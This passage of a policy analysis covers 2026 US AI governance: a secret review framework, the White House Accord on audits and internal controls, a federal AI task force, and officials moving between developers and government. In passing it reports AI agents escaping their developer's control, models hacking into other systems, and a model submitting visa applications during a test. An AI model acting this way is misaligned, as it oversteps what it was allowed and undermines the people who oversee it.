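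A reported provision would go beyond earlier practice by requiring developers to keep the model in a secure environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. Companies often use a new model internally for months before selling it, and OpenAI's escaped agents that summer had partly relied on an unreleased model. Restricting internal use would therefore address a real danger, but the restriction would last only 30 days and apply only when a developer volunteers.

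In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the secret framework. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security, but warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models. But open developers avoid a 30-day delay by being left out.

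Other critics thought that the framework gave the government too much power over developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said much the same of the June order. The two complaints are compatible, because a secret licensing system could burden large developers and still shut out their smaller competitors. People outside the meetings would need to read the framework to determine whether it does both.

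### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. The companies also said they would try to stop their models from hacking into other systems, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that theirs had done so.

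*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "police yourselves", which is closer to what the companies signed.

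In October Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. No developer has a seat among its leaders. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and before its first official meeting the task force told all AI companies to report and immediately fix such behaviour, as Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. But when the task force met on 15 October, it didn't discuss any new laws or rules. It has until mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI.

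The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the following deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

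The companies appear to be drafting those minimum standards themselves. The White House describes the standards as internal, and its statement doesn't name an agency or standards body to write them. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. The group could press for stricter wording, but the administration has not announced any power to reject a weak draft. Each of the six companies may therefore set a different minimum.

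Much of this is familiar to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which already had safety teams and had to publish and follow safety frameworks under California's SB 53. The outside auditor is the most substantial addition, since neither California nor New York requires one, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will check the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from strict accreditation, but the question is a good one, because an auditor has little room to fail a company that chooses it, pays it and sets the standards for the audit.

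For now, the Accord mostly commits the companies to checking themselves, but their promises might still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promised an audit and never carried it out could face such a case. With Ferguson on the task force, the agency would at least know what the companies had promised. Congress could also treat the Accord as a minimum to build on, as Biden did with the 2023 promises.

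### Staff who change sides

Executives who sit on a board keep their own employer. Other people change employers altogether, and they bring what they know with them.

| Person | From | To | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK government AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute | October 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | A research nonprofit; OpenAI until 2021 | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety | April 2024 |
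| Paul Nakasone | NSA director until February 2024 | OpenAI's board | June 2024 |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, an investment firm where he kept his post | White House AI adviser | January 2025 |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, which supplies data to developers | White House science office, director | March 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, director until February 2025 | Anthropic | 2025 |
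| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Federal personnel office, director | July 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |

The argument for hiring from developers is strongest for the testing institutes. People who have never trained or attacked a frontier model will struggle to find its weak points, and most people with that experience have worked for a developer. The institutes couldn't have found the flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards with generalists alone. A government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would depend even more on what companies chose to tell it.

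The argument against these moves is that officials may favour a former employer, or one they hope to join. US law addresses part of this risk. Officials may not work on a matter in which they have a financial interest unless they get a waiver, and they must normally stay out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year. After leaving, senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, or two for the most senior. Former officials may never represent a company in a specific dispute or contract they handled personally. The rules for former officials mostly restrict direct contact with the government, so they can usually still advise colleagues on how to approach their old agency.

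Sacks is the hardest case to defend. He was a part-time official, limited to 130 days a year, and the White House gave him waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency while he kept some investments in them. He had sold others, and his opposition to regulation was sincere and long-standing, but the waivers made his conflict of interest legal without removing it. He had already left the adviser's job when he reportedly persuaded Trump not to sign the May draft, so his influence didn't depend on the position.

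Kupor is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, while his former firm is a main donor to the super PAC Leading the Future. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, and the agency he once led now decides which models the federal framework covers. Neither connection shows that anyone acted improperly, but both are why officials should publish the reasons for their decisions. That is difficult when the test is classified and the framework is secret.

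Kelly ran the American institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, and joined the company months after leaving. Nobody has produced evidence that she treated it leniently. Her job there concerns the use of AI in areas such as health and education, not lobbying. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer might be tougher than average, since finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a security team. A lawyer writing the rules has no such incentive, so governments should probably worry less about testers who move to developers than about people who draft regulations and do the same.

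Britain was stricter with Sunak, whose government had founded the institute that tests Anthropic's models. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the UK government or advise the companies on UK policy until July 2026, two years after he left office. Longer bans would protect the public better, but they would also put off recruits from industry, because their knowledge may be out of date by the time they are allowed to use it again.

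Hiring former officials can also backfire. Anthropic hired Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at Biden's National Security Council, just as Trump replaced the administration they knew. Trump's allies have held such hires against the company, and the hires did not visibly protect it in June 2026.
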